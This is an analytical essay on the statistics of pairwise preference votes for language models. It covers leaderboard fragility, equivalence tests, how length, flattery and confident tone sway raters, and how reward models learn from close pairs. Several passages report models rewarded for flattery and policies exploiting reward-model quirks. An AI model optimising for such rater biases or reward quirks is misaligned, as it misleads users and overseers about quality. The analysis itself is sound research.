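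One of the two prompts was about making Python classes that others could install, and the other was a request for C++ projects to put on a student's CV. The researchers showed the answers to GPT-5.1, which rated the stronger model's answer clearly better both times. The voters may have been careless, or they may have wanted something shorter or simpler. An unusual preference isn't necessarily a mistake, so disagreement with GPT-5.1 is not a good reason to delete the votes.

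Huang and colleagues chose the votes whose removal would do the most to change the leader, which is a much harsher test than removing votes at random. When they removed a random 1% of the votes, the leader kept first place in 77 of 100 trials. The result is also largely due to how close the leading models were. Changing the leader took 38 further deletions after they removed every vote involving the runner-up, and 63 after they removed the second- to fifth-placed models.

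On MT-Bench, changing the top-ranked model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes (2.7%). The researchers suggest that expert raters and carefully designed questions made the ranking harder to change. These may have helped, but MT-Bench also had only six models, which varied widely in strength. In the same check on 109,892 professional basketball games, removing 17 games (0.015%) changed the top team, even though the results of games don't depend on raters' judgment. When two competitors are nearly equal, a few results will decide which one ranks first, however good the data are.

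Arena also publishes ranks in which models share a place when their confidence intervals overlap. It took 29 votes to change which models were in first place on that list. Shared places describe the two versions of GPT-4 better than a strict order does, but they don't show that the models are equal.

### Testing for equality within a tolerance

A non-significant result can mean that there is no difference worth mentioning or that the study was too small to find one. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) describes confusing the two as one of the most widespread errors in the scientific literature. Microsoft's 2018 definition of human parity in translation makes this error easy to commit.

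No study can prove that two models are exactly equal, but a large enough one can show that any difference is smaller than a stated tolerance. In an equivalence test, researchers first choose the tolerance, such as 5 percentage points either side of a 50% win rate. They then run two tests, one to rule out a win rate above 55% and the other to rule out a win rate below 45%. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, they call the models equivalent within that tolerance. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the win rate lies entirely between 45% and 55%.

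*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the four possible results of combining an equivalence test with an ordinary significance test. The table gives an invented example of each, with a tolerance of 0.05.

| Decisive votes | Win rate | 95% interval | 90% interval | Significant difference | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52% | 42.2–61.8% | 43.8–60.2% | No | No |
| 2,000 | 51% | 48.8–53.2% | 49.2–52.8% | No | Yes |
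| 10,000 | 52% | 51.0–53.0% | 51.2–52.8% | Yes | Yes |
| 500 | 58% | 53.7–62.3% | 54.4–61.6% | Yes | No |

The 100-vote study and the 10,000-vote study have the same win rate, but 100 votes are too few to tell whether raters have a real preference or whether it is large enough to matter. With 10,000 votes, the researchers can conclude that the preference is real but smaller than the minimum they had decided would matter.

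The same rule leads to different conclusions about two detection experiments in which accuracy was near 50%. In the GPT-3 news test, the 95% interval for accuracy was 49–54%, so those readers' performance was equivalent to guessing if a tolerance of five points either way is acceptable. The Finnish Turing test's interval of about 35–67% was much too wide to support that conclusion.

If two models are equal, Lakens's sample-size formula, adapted to votes, gives about 2.71/Δ² decisive votes for 90% power, where Δ is the tolerance. That is about 1,080 votes for a tolerance of 0.05 and 6,760 for 0.02, slightly more than are needed to detect margins of those sizes. A developer who wants to replace a model with a cheaper one may only need to know that the new model isn't noticeably worse, which takes just one of the two tests and about 5,350 votes at a tolerance of 0.02.

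The tolerance should depend on what the result will be used for. Lakens suggests that researchers with no practical or theoretical basis for a tolerance use the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. This reflects what the study can detect, but it can make a weak claim sound strong. With 100 votes, the tolerance would be about 0.16, so a model that loses 65–35 would count as equivalent to its rival. Tomek and colleagues recommend stating the tolerance prominently and justifying it, which would at least help readers spot such a claim.

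### What more votes cannot fix

These formulas treat votes as independent, but voters can share influences, such as news coverage of a model or a feature of the website. If the correlation among all the votes is ρ, no number of votes gives more information than 1/ρ independent votes. With a correlation of 0.001, that limit is 1,000, so a test for a margin of 0.05 would never reach 90% power, which requires about 1,050 independent votes.

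Lee checked whether Arena votes on the same prompt were correlated and found almost no effect. But nearly every prompt had only one vote, so there were very few votes to compare. The check also doesn't measure influences that voters share across prompts.

A bias that most voters share is more harmful, because extra votes make the wrong answer look more certain. Suppose careful readers would prefer the first answer by a margin of 0.02, but ordinary voters like longer answers, and this shifts the margin by 0.05 towards the second, longer one. The second answer then leads by 0.03. With about 2,900 votes, the study has a 90% chance of finding a significant preference for the worse answer. A narrow confidence interval means only that the study has measured these voters' choices precisely.

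Low rater sensitivity (β) can also make a study unaffordable. For a close pair, the margin is roughly proportional to β, so a study needs four times as many votes if raters are half as sensitive and a hundred times as many if they are a tenth as sensitive. Random guessing by some raters also shrinks the margin. If attentive raters would produce a margin of 0.06 but 40% of votes are guesses, the margin falls to 0.036 and the study needs about 2,030 votes instead of 731. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier case study in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places in a ranking.

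When β is zero, no number of votes will help, and an equivalence test can make the problem harder to see. Ten thousand guesses will split almost evenly and give a 90% interval less than two percentage points wide, so the two answers will easily pass as equivalent even if one of them is wrong.

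## What decides a vote when the quality difference is small

Raters who can't tell which of two answers is better may choose the longer one, or the one that flatters them, rather than guess at random. Length, formatting, tone and flattery are surface features, which can sway a vote without making the answer better. When the answers differ greatly in quality, these features still sway votes but seldom change which answer wins.

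### A vote with two terms

A surface term added to the Bradley–Terry model shows why. Let Δq be the difference in quality between two answers and Δs the difference in some surface feature. The chance that a rater picks the first answer is then

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(βΔq + γΔs))),

where β is the rater's sensitivity to quality, as before, and γ is how strongly the surface feature moves the choice. Suppose that better presentation always adds 0.5 to an answer's side of the sum. The table shows how often the better answer wins as its lead in quality shrinks.

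| Lead in quality (βΔq) | Better answer also looks better | Both look alike | Worse answer looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 92% | 88% | 82% |
| 1.0 | 82% | 73% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 62% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 67% | 55% | 43% |

Raters give presentation the same weight in every row, but it affects the vote more when the quality difference is small. When the better answer leads by 2 in quality, presentation shifts the vote by about 11 percentage points, and the better answer wins comfortably either way. When it leads by only 0.2, presentation shifts the vote by 24 points, enough for the worse answer to win most of the votes if it looks better.

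The quality and presentation terms will vary from pair to pair. If they are independent and normally distributed around zero, with standard deviation a for quality and b for presentation, raters will lean toward the worse answer in a share arctan(b/a)/π of the pairs. When b is 0.5, that share is 8% if a is 2, 15% if a is 1 and 25% if a is 0.5.

As in the original formula, we can't tell from votes whether a small quality term comes from similar answers or from insensitive raters. Surface features could therefore have more influence on votes even if raters haven't got worse.

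### What HUMAINE's raters rewarded

By June 2026, Prolific's HUMAINE study had collected 50,769 decisive votes on 51 models. The predictions mentioned earlier were based on the length, structure, hedging and flattery in each conversation, and on quality scores from language models. At best, they were correct about 66% of the time.

Several attempts to improve on this failed. Predictions from numerical summaries of each text's meaning were right only 59% of the time, apparently because these summaries capture topic better than quality. A language model that read both conversations and named a likely winner changed the result by about a point, even when it also saw the rater's past reasoning. In another attempt, a language model explained choices it had already seen, and Prolific turned the explanations into features, such as whether an answer committed to a recommendation. Scoring those features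 without knowing the winner made predictions 1.4 points worse, so the explanations had fitted the choices only in hindsight.

Close pairs accounted for most of the difficulty in prediction. Pairs with a clear winner were easy to predict, and their measured quality gap was more than twice as large.

Prolific also reports that a single factor, roughly how much someone preferred one model overall, explains 65% of the variation in the five ratings on its form, and thinks the match with the 66% accuracy is probably no coincidence. But there is no obvious reason for the two figures to match, because they are on different scales. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, while the largest factor among five unrelated ratings would explain only about 20% of their variation.

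Prolific counted how often the more effective answer won without being longer or more flattering, and how often a less effective answer won while being longer or more flattering. The first happened 2.49 times as often as the second (95% interval 2.39 to 2.60).

That ratio seems to describe only about a quarter of the votes. In the rest, the more effective answer may also have been the longer one, for example. The share of contests decided on surface rose from 6.6% towards 9%, while the lead of substance over surface fell from about 10 points in mid-2025 to about 6 in 2026. If these shares use the same definitions as the ratio, wins on substance fell from about 17% of votes to 15%, and the ratio fell from about 2.5 to 1.7. An overall ratio of 2.49 is hard to reconcile with so large a fall unless most of the votes came early, so the trend is best read as approximate.

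A second analysis estimates each feature's effect separately. An odds ratio of 1.12 means that an output with one standard deviation more of a feature has 1.12 times the odds of winning.

| Feature | Odds ratio, all votes | Odds ratio, models held fixed | Win rate with one standard deviation more, against an equally strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 1.49 | 1.28 | 56% |
| Flattery | 1.33 | 1.12 | 53% |
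| Length | 0.94 | 0.96 | 49% |

The logarithms of the values in the middle column can be used as the coefficients in the two-term model, 0.25 for effectiveness and 0.11 for flattery. An answer that is one standard deviation more effective would therefore lose its advantage if its rival were a little over two standard deviations more flattering.

Holding the models fixed, which means adjusting for each model's general strength, removes about 60% of the flattery effect. For the adjustment to shrink the effect, the more flattering models must have tended to win. Prolific attributes the reduction to weak models that happen to flatter, but those models would lose more often, which would make the unadjusted figure too low rather than too high.

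Raters also slightly disfavoured answers whose confidence matched the evidence (an odds ratio of 0.91). Hosking and colleagues had already found in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) that an assertive tone made crowdworkers perceive fewer factual errors. The language models they tested are long out of date, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. HUMAINE suggests that people still reward confidence, although it doesn't test whether confidence hides errors.

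Prolific sells access to human raters, so it has a commercial interest in finding that ordinary people judge well. Its quality scores also come from language models. If a language model misses a mistake, it scores the wrong answer as effective, and a rater who misses the same mistake seems to have rewarded substance. The 2.5-to-1 ratio is therefore weak evidence that people notice the subtle errors that might separate two strong answers.

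### Longer answers on other platforms

HUMAINE's finding that length doesn't help is unusual. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard built into a chat application, where users occasionally compare the next reply from their current model with another model's. Replies 2,000 tokens shorter than the alternative won 20% of the time, and replies 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Users could also call a tie. Assuming that being shown on the left or right didn't affect a reply's chances, about 13% of these comparisons were ties, and the longer reply won 77% of the rest.

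These raw win rates combine the effect of length with the effects of everything that tends to accompany it. Two thousand tokens is about 1,500 English words, so one reply may have answered the question fully while the other barely began to answer it. Users also favoured replies that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users may subconsciously take a wait as a sign of careful thought, but adds that an unmeasured difference between the replies could explain the pattern.

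In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how document length affected lawyers' choices. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write legal documents at three levels of quality, and 51 lawyers compared them in pairs. The lawyers chose the document from the higher level 66.9% of the time. Because the better documents were usually longer, the researchers then regenerated the weaker document in some pairs to reverse which one was longer, and returning lawyers judged 300 of the new pairs.

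They estimate that about two thirds of the lawyers' original preference beyond chance, or 11 of the 17 points, was associated with length. Without that effect, the lawyers would have chosen the better document about 56% of the time. The estimate assumes that being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it, and that rewriting the weaker document changed nothing else that affected the lawyers' choices. A longer version may also cover more of the law, so some of the 11 points could reflect real quality.

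Tone is just as hard to separate from quality. Arena had a language model label the tone of chatbot answers, and very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, perhaps because some users ask a chatbot to make fun of them, which makes an insulting answer a good one.

HUMAINE may differ on length because its raters compared whole conversations rather than single replies, and many of them disliked reading so much. In their comments, they praised the same models for being thorough and criticised them for "walls of text". The difference may also come from how length was measured. HUMAINE's surface scores come from language models, which may penalise padding when they judge verbosity, whereas a token count includes padding and useful detail alike.

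### How a leaderboard corrects for style

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced "style control" on Chatbot Arena. Style control fits the two-term model to the votes, with one score for each language model and one coefficient for each of four surface features: length, headers, bold text and lists. For each feature, it divides the difference between the two answers by their total, so a 20-token gap counts for more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

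The method estimates the coefficients mostly from variation among each model's own answers. If one model beats another more often when its answer is unusually long, the method attributes the extra wins to length. It then subtracts the advantage of each model's usual style from that model's score.

Length had a coefficient of 0.249, while no formatting feature had one above 0.031. If two models were otherwise equal, the one whose answer was one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of the time. Correcting for length and formatting moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th.

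Whether such a correction is fair depends on why longer answers win. Suppose model A beats model B 60% of the time and usually writes answers one standard deviation longer. Subtracting 0.249 from the log of the odds lowers A's win rate to 54%. That is the right figure if voters favor length itself. But if A's answers are longer because they are more complete, the correction removes something users wanted, and the right figure is 60%. If completeness accounts for half of the effect, the right figure is 57%. LMSYS acknowledges the problem and gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better.

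If style were only a bias, correcting for it should bring a ranking closer to independent tests of ability. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) found no sign of this in 137,293 decisive votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. Correcting for formatting slightly lowered the ranking's correlation with all seven benchmarks used in the paper. For the broadest, the Epoch Capabilities Index, the correlation fell from 0.717 to 0.703, and to 0.635 after a further correction for length and language. None of the declines from correcting for formatting was statistically clear, so the corrected ranking may be no worse.

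Controlling for style can still change an individual model's rank a great deal. On Compar:IA's public leaderboard in July 2026, it moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. In HUMAINE, though, removing the influence of flattery, length and unfounded confidence barely changed the order (a correlation of 0.99).

One set of corrections may not suit every task. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena stopped applying style control by default to its search leaderboard in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat. In May 2026, it began correcting for voters' tendency to favour the answer on the left in one type of comparison. This correction is easier to defend than style control because an answer's position on the screen doesn't affect how complete it is.

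### Can voters still judge strong models?

Goedecke argues in *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?* that people can't reliably judge answers from models at or above the level of GPT-4, and that they give too much weight to style. When he asked Arena about Lord Cornwallis's policies in British-ruled India, two models gave long answers that broadly agreed but emphasised different points, and he couldn't say which was better.

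His other main example is Llama 4 Maverick. An experimental version that wrote very long answers full of emoji ranked 2nd on Arena, while the ordinary version ranked 32nd. Arena called the experimental version "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The customisation may have changed more than style, but the 30-place gap suggests that a developer can win many votes by appealing to voters' tastes.

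The Cornwallis answers are weaker evidence. If both were accurate and equally useful, there was no difference in quality for Goedecke to miss, and a historian might also have been unable to choose between them.

Liu (2026) compared two predictors of the winner in 98,000 Arena votes: the models' overall win rates and eleven simple features of the text, mostly length and formatting. When the two models' win rates were far apart, both predictors did about equally well, with an AUC of about 0.73 each. When the win rates were within five percentage points of each other, the AUC fell to 0.53 for win rates and 0.585 for the text features. Liu concludes that formatting decides the winner when models are evenly matched.

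But choosing models with similar win rates guarantees that win rates will predict very little. Evenly matched models can also give answers of very different quality to the same question, and the better answer may also be better organised. Even taken at face value, an AUC of 0.585 leaves most of the outcome unexplained. The coefficient for word count fell by 76% in close contests, so the influence of a surface feature can weaken as the gap between models narrows.

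Prolific takes the more optimistic view that voters still reward substance but differ in how they judge it. Effectiveness still affects votes when the models are held fixed, which supports the first claim. So does the earlier finding that Arena's voters chose the stronger model just as often through 2024, although those models are now old. The evidence for the second claim is that a model's share of wins in the most common match-ups varies by 25 to 40 points between groups of raters with different judging styles. But Prolific infers those styles from the same ratings that include the vote, so the comparison exaggerates how much the styles explain.

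Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, don't fit this view well. In HUMAINE's data, they got top marks for helpfulness and completeness but ranked in the bottom half by people's preferences. Prolific thinks people preferred livelier answers. Raters may also have missed the extra quality, or the marks may have been too high.

Zilinskas and colleagues found little sign that formatting matters more between the strongest models, as it should if voters rely on it when the content is too hard to judge. A one-standard-deviation increase in bold text was associated with 20.3% higher odds of winning among the lowest-rated models and 13.5% higher odds among the highest-rated. More lists were associated with higher odds among the lowest-rated models and lower odds among the highest-rated, although headers helped slightly more among the highest-rated. This evidence is limited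 because the models' ratings come from the same votes. Bold text also mattered much less when users had continued the conversation before voting (3.1% higher odds, compared with 15.8% after a single turn). Those users may have been judging more carefully, or they may have had different reasons for using the site.

### What asking people twice would settle

Prolific's planned repeat study would show how much of the unpredictable third of votes is due to chance. Suppose no one could predict more than 66% of votes, even with full knowledge of each rater's leanings. People would then repeat their choice 55% of the time (0.66² + 0.34²) if all votes were equally uncertain, and 66% of the time if 32% of votes were certain and the rest were coin tosses. Any other mix would give a figure in between.

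A repeat rate above 66% would therefore show that votes could be predicted more accurately, unless raters were just remembering their first answer. If the rate were 82%, the true limit would be somewhere between 82% and 90%. The remaining votes would then reflect a stable preference that Prolific's methods had missed, such as a liking for advice that fits the rater's own situation.

An agreement rate near 55% would mean that chance decides many votes, as expected if raters often see no difference between strong answers. It wouldn't show whether the answers were equally good, and a high rate wouldn't prove that people judge well. Researchers would still need to check the answers independently to tell whether votes reflected taste or missed errors.

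## What a reward model learns from labels on close pairs

Developers usually train reward models on preference votes without knowing which votes reflect taste, missed errors or chance. The data record only which answer a rater chose, so a guess counts as much as a careful judgment. How the guesses affect the reward model depends on its loss, the number that training is meant to reduce.

### The push from one label

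If the chosen answer has score r_c and the rejected answer has score r_r, the loss for that pair is

−log σ(r_c − r_r), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, except that the scores include the raters' sensitivity, β. If the formula describes the raters correctly, the gap between two scores estimates β(q₁ − q₂), so less sensitive raters produce a reward model whose scores are closer together.

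If g is the reward model's score for the chosen answer minus its score for the rejected one, the gradient of the loss with respect to g is −(1 − σ(g)). Each label therefore pushes g up with a strength of 1 − σ(g), which is the probability the model had given to the opposite label. When the two scores are equal, the strength is 0.5. When the model already scores the better answer 2 points higher, another label for that answer pushes with a strength of only 0.12, while a label for the worse answer pushes back with a strength of 0.88, so one mistaken label cancels about seven correct ones.

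Zhao points out that this loss constrains only differences between scores. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the loss. When Arena's voters say that both answers are bad, they give information that a reward model trained only on winners can't use.

### Many coin flips

If raters pick the first answer with probability p, the average push on its lead is

p(1 − σ(g)) − (1 − p)σ(g) = p − σ(g).

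The gap therefore settles where σ(g) equals p. If raters choose at random, the gap settles at zero, and the reward model scores the two answers as equally good, even if one contains an error that the raters missed.

Random votes average out only when there are many of them. Suppose the two answers in each of 100 pairs are equally good and differ only in whether they open with a greeting, and raters choose between them at random. The reward model will typically learn a bonus or penalty of about 0.2 for greetings, since the standard error of the reward gap is 2/√n for n votes. With 10,000 votes, the bonus or penalty would be about 0.02.

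The next stage of training magnifies a gap of 0.2. In RLHF, developers adjust the language model to raise its score, minus a penalty, weighted by λ, for moving away from the original model. Zhao shows that the ideal solution multiplies the original odds between two answers by exp(g/λ), where g is the gap in their scores. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) used 0.1 for the equivalent setting in its preference training. With λ = 0.1, a gap of 0.2 turns even odds into 88 to 12. If a model originally opened half its answers with a greeting, chance in 100 votes could raise that share to 88% or lower it to 12%. Real training only approximates this solution, but it moves in the same direction.

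Random guesses do more damage when raters miss a real difference. Suppose raters spot half of all factual errors. When they spot one, they choose the correct answer 90% of the time; otherwise they guess. Overall, they choose the correct answer 70% of the time. A reward model with a single penalty for errors will set that penalty at about 0.85, compared with 2.2 if raters had spotted every error.

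A more capable reward model might distinguish obvious errors from subtle ones, and would then learn the full penalty of 2.2 for obvious errors and none for subtle ones. It would predict votes better, but training a language model on its scores would not teach that model to avoid subtle errors. If the raters who miss an error also favour the longer or more polished answer, the reward model will learn to reward length or polish instead.

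### How much information a close pair holds

Votes on close pairs have the least value under Lee's measure. But in active learning, where an algorithm chooses which pairs to send to raters, it often selects close pairs. Both positions follow from the same formula.

Fisher information measures how precisely votes can determine an unknown number. If each vote carries information I, then n votes estimate that number with a standard error of about 1/√(nI). Under the Bradley–Terry model, let y be 1 if the rater picks the first answer and 0 otherwise, and let Δq be the quality difference. The derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to Δq is β(y − p), and the information is the variance of that derivative:

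I = β²p(1 − p).

For a given β, this is greatest when p is 1/2. If 98% of raters prefer one answer, almost every vote is predictable, so the votes provide little evidence of whether the lead is large or very large.

Lee's measure concerns whether there is any difference at all, which votes can establish only if the standard error is small compared with the difference. Votes on close pairs measure the difference most precisely, but showing that such a small difference isn't zero takes even more precision. The relevant quantity, Δq² × I, is about 4δ² for a close pair, so it shrinks with the square of the margin.

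| True difference Δq | Votes for the better answer, β = 1 | Information per vote, β = 1 | Votes for the better answer, β = 0.25 | Information per vote, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.248 | 51% | 0.016 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 56% | 0.015 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 73% | 0.012 |

For a true difference of 0.2, lowering the raters' sensitivity β from 1 to 0.25 reduces the better answer's share of votes only from 55% to 51%, but it cuts the information in each vote about sixteenfold. With 1,000 votes, the standard error of the estimated difference is 0.06 for the more sensitive raters and 0.25 for the less sensitive ones. The second error is larger than the difference itself, so the estimate may well favour the wrong answer. The less sensitive raters would need about 16,000 votes to match the others' precision.

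The pair is just as close in both cases and p(1 − p) hardly changes, so nearly all the lost information comes from the drop in β². When the true difference is 4, the same drop in sensitivity reduces the information by only about 30%. Close pairs therefore lose their value when raters become less able to tell outputs apart, not simply because the outputs are close.

The table assumes that a rater is equally sensitive to every kind of difference. Real raters may notice large differences easily and miss small ones. If β is 1 for a difference of 1 but 0.25 for a difference of 0.2, a vote on the closer pair gives about a thirteenth as much information. It would be better to give such raters pairs that differ more.

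### Reward models on strong or similar answers

Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) was an early report that reward models are less accurate at comparing good answers. The researchers trained models of up to 52 billion parameters on crowdworkers' choices, then tested them on comparisons in which both answers scored above a threshold. The higher the threshold, the less often the reward model predicted the crowdworkers' choice.

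The researchers give three reasons for the lower accuracy. Telling sophisticated answers apart may take more ability, the training data contain few excellent answers, and two answers that both score highly usually have similar scores. The last reason would lower accuracy even for a perfect reward model, because raters' choices are less predictable when the scores are close.

They also found that the accuracy of a reward model trained only on helpfulness closely followed σ(g), where g is the gap, so the model was right about 73% of the time when the gap was 1. The closeness of high-scoring answers probably explains only part of the decline in accuracy. It would explain all of it if accuracy followed σ(g) among those answers too, but the researchers report that the scores become less well calibrated as they rise.

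In another experiment that supports this, the researchers split the comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained language models to raise the score from the first. Early in training, both reward models scored the answers similarly, but later the second scored them lower. Some of the later gains apparently came from quirks of the first reward model. The researchers expected diminishing returns once answers scored highly enough, and recommended collecting new comparisons as the language model improved.

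Newly collected comparisons, however, tend to be closer. Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons for *Llama 2* (2023), in weekly batches, using the latest versions of the model. Annotators had to choose one of two answers and rate it significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (a category that included "unsure"). As the models improved, the share in the last category grew. RLHF thus produces more close pairs as it improves a model, at least when annotators compare versions of that same model.

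The table shows how often two of Meta's reward models for helpfulness predicted the annotator's choice. The second used a larger target gap, or margin, for stronger preferences.

| Annotator's rating of the chosen answer | Margin m | Accuracy without margins | Accuracy with margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 3 | 79.1% | 80.7% |
| Better | 2 | 66.9% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 1 | 59.8% | 60.5% |
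| Negligibly better or unsure | 0 | 54.5% | 54.3% |
| All pairs | | 62.5% | 62.9% |

If annotators were mostly guessing on the closest pairs, the reward model's 54% accuracy there may be close to the best possible, because random guesses can't be predicted. Disagreement among labellers also limits accuracy on whole datasets. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites 72.6% agreement among the people who labelled training data for an earlier OpenAI system. By the agreement formula given earlier, even a perfect predictor would match a single labeller's vote on only 73% to 84% of those pairs, depending on how the margins vary from pair to pair.

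### Margins and filters

Llama 2's margin m changes the loss to −log σ(r_c − r_r − m), so the push becomes 1 − σ(g − m). With m = 3, a label still pushes by 0.5 when the gap has reached 3, as hard as an ordinary label does at a gap of zero. For pairs in the lowest category, m is zero and the loss is unchanged, so the margin gives clear preferences more weight without reducing the weight of guesses.

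The margin term raised accuracy by only 1.6 points on the clearest pairs and hardly changed it on the closest. Smaller margins, from 0 to 1, gave almost the same results. The larger margins also split the scores into two clusters near the extremes, and Meta warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such shifts.

Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because its benefit shrank as the data grew. Instead, it discarded every pair in which annotators had rated one answer only slightly or marginally better, both for the reward model and for direct training on preferences. Annotators could also improve the answer they had chosen by editing it, which produced a ranking of three answers and allowed a clear difference even at the top of the quality range. Meta doesn't compare training with and without the discarded pairs, so we can't tell from this how well the filter worked.

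In the same paper, Meta also filtered its supervised training data for code, keeping only examples that an earlier Llama model gave full marks for correctness and style. Benchmark scores fell at first because the filter had mostly removed hard problems, so Meta revised some of the hardest examples until they passed. This filter applied to single examples, but dropping close preference pairs could cause the same problem if annotators are least sure about hard questions.

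Lambert writes that most developers reduce graded preferences to a chosen and a rejected answer, and that using the strength of a preference hasn't become standard practice. But some researchers still discard pairs whose scores are too close. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), which trains a model to describe another model's internal representations in words, samples eight candidate outputs and pairs the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. It keeps the pair only if their scores differ by more than 0.2.

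If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of eight outputs are on average 2.8 standard deviations apart, compared with 1.1 for two picked at random. But these scores come from automatic measures. When people provide the labels, nobody knows in advance which of eight strong answers is the best, and raters may not be able to tell the answers apart well enough to find out.

### Sorting pairs by preference strength

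Wang and colleagues tested more directly what reward models learn from pairs of different preference strength. They trained ten reward models on Anthropic's public preference data, each with the pairs in a different order. They defined a pair's preference strength as the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's, averaged over the ten models. For about a quarter of the pairs, this was negative, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected answer higher even though they had trained on those labels.

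The researchers then sorted the pairs by strength into ten equal groups and trained a new reward model on each.

| Pairs used for training | Accuracy on the validation set |
|---|---|
| Weakest 20% (strength below zero) | Worse than chance |
| Next 20% (strength near zero) | About 50% |
| Next 50% | Clearly better than chance |
| Strongest 10% | Good, but not the best |

The result for the weakest pairs is partly circular. The ten reward models learned the patterns that most labels follow, so the sorting puts labels that break those patterns at the bottom. A reward model trained only on those labels will predict the opposite of the usual patterns, whether the labels are mistakes or the honest preferences of a minority.

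GPT-4's verdicts suggest that many of these labels are mistakes. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on only 16.4% of the 500 weakest validation pairs, compared with 54.4% of pairs with strength near zero and 95.6% of the 500 strongest. Reversing the labels of the weakest training pairs also made those pairs useful for training. But GPT-4 may share the reward models' biases, and where raters disagree about which output is better, reversing labels only removes the minority's view.

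In one pair with an average gap of 0.003, a user asks for help with an outdoor running routine. Both answers are questions, one about what kind of running the user is interested in and the other about what kind of programme they are looking for. It's hard to see what anyone could learn from a vote between them.

Some pairs near zero may not be like this, because preference strength is measured with reward models, which can fail to detect a difference that careful raters could. Training on the near-zero pairs alone also doesn't show what effect they would have when combined with the rest of the data.

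On the strongest pairs, the training loss quickly fell to almost zero while the validation loss rose, and Wang and colleagues concluded that the reward model was learning surface patterns. For example, when one answer refuses to give out a singer's home address and the other offers it, a reward model can pick the preferred answer by recognising a refusal, without learning much about what makes answers good.

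Label smoothing helped with these pairs. It treats each label as having a small probability α of being wrong. With α = 0.1, the loss is lowest when the two outputs' rewards differ by log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, whereas with a single ordinary label the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. A stronger penalty for overconfidence may also limit the harm from guesses, but smoothing every label by the same amount doesn't distinguish guesses from other labels.

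### Training on ties

If raters can call a tie, developers can use that judgment in training. One way is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Zhao shows that DPO uses the same loss as before but replaces the score gap with a measure of how much training has raised the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one, relative to the original model. Coin-flip labels therefore have the same effect as in a reward model, but they act directly on the language model's probabilities.

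*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) gives tied pairs their own term in the loss. It uses either Davidson's model, introduced earlier, or the Rao–Kupper model, in which an answer has to lead by more than a threshold to be likely to win. In both, a tie pulls the gap between the two answers' rewards towards zero.

The advantage of tie labels over forced guesses is easiest to see in how each label changes the reward gap g. Under Davidson's model, the derivative of a tie's log-likelihood with respect to g is −sinh(g/2)/(2cosh(g/2) + ν), where ν measures how readily raters call ties. The table compares this with the derivative for two votes under the ordinary loss.

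| Current lead of the first answer | Vote for the first | Vote for the second | Average of the two votes | Tie, with ν = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | +0.12 | −0.88 | −0.38 | −0.33 |

A tie label has nearly the same effect as the average of many coin flips, but without the randomness. If the reward model already scores two answers equally, a tie leaves the scores unchanged, while a forced guess always moves one above the other. Allowing ties would have prevented most of the accidental preference for greetings in the earlier example.

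Tie labels don't help when raters miss an error. If a rater calls a tie because both answers look right, but one contains an error, the reward model learns not to penalize that error. Random choices between the two answers have the same effect on average, but less consistently, because some of them push the two scores apart.

### Weak answers with a clear difference

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested whether good preference data requires good answers. They proposed that a consistent difference between two answers can improve a model that already writes better than both.

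Their main experiment started with an 8-billion-parameter model that had been trained on worked examples but not yet on preferences. For each prompt, they took answers from two small models of the same family and labelled the larger model's answer as better, without anyone reading either. They trained the 8-billion model on these pairs with DPO and compared the result with training on the data for Tülu 3, an openly published recipe that used much larger models to write answers and GPT-4o to judge them.

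| Preference data | Average over 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3 data | 63.0 |

The best of the cheap datasets matched Tülu 3's, although GPT-4o rated its chosen answers 3.98 out of 5, compared with 4.44 for Tülu 3's. In an earlier experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model started with an average score of 63.9. Training it to imitate answers from weaker models lowered the average to 56.1, while training it to prefer those answers to even weaker ones raised it to 64.5.

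The researchers explain the result with a simplified mathematical model. Two weak teachers both make mistakes, but the direction from the worse teacher to the better one points partly towards the truth. A student that moves in that direction can improve as long as the teachers' other errors don't reinforce its own, and they are unlikely to when there are many independent ways to be wrong. The student will eventually start learning those errors too, so training has to stop in time.

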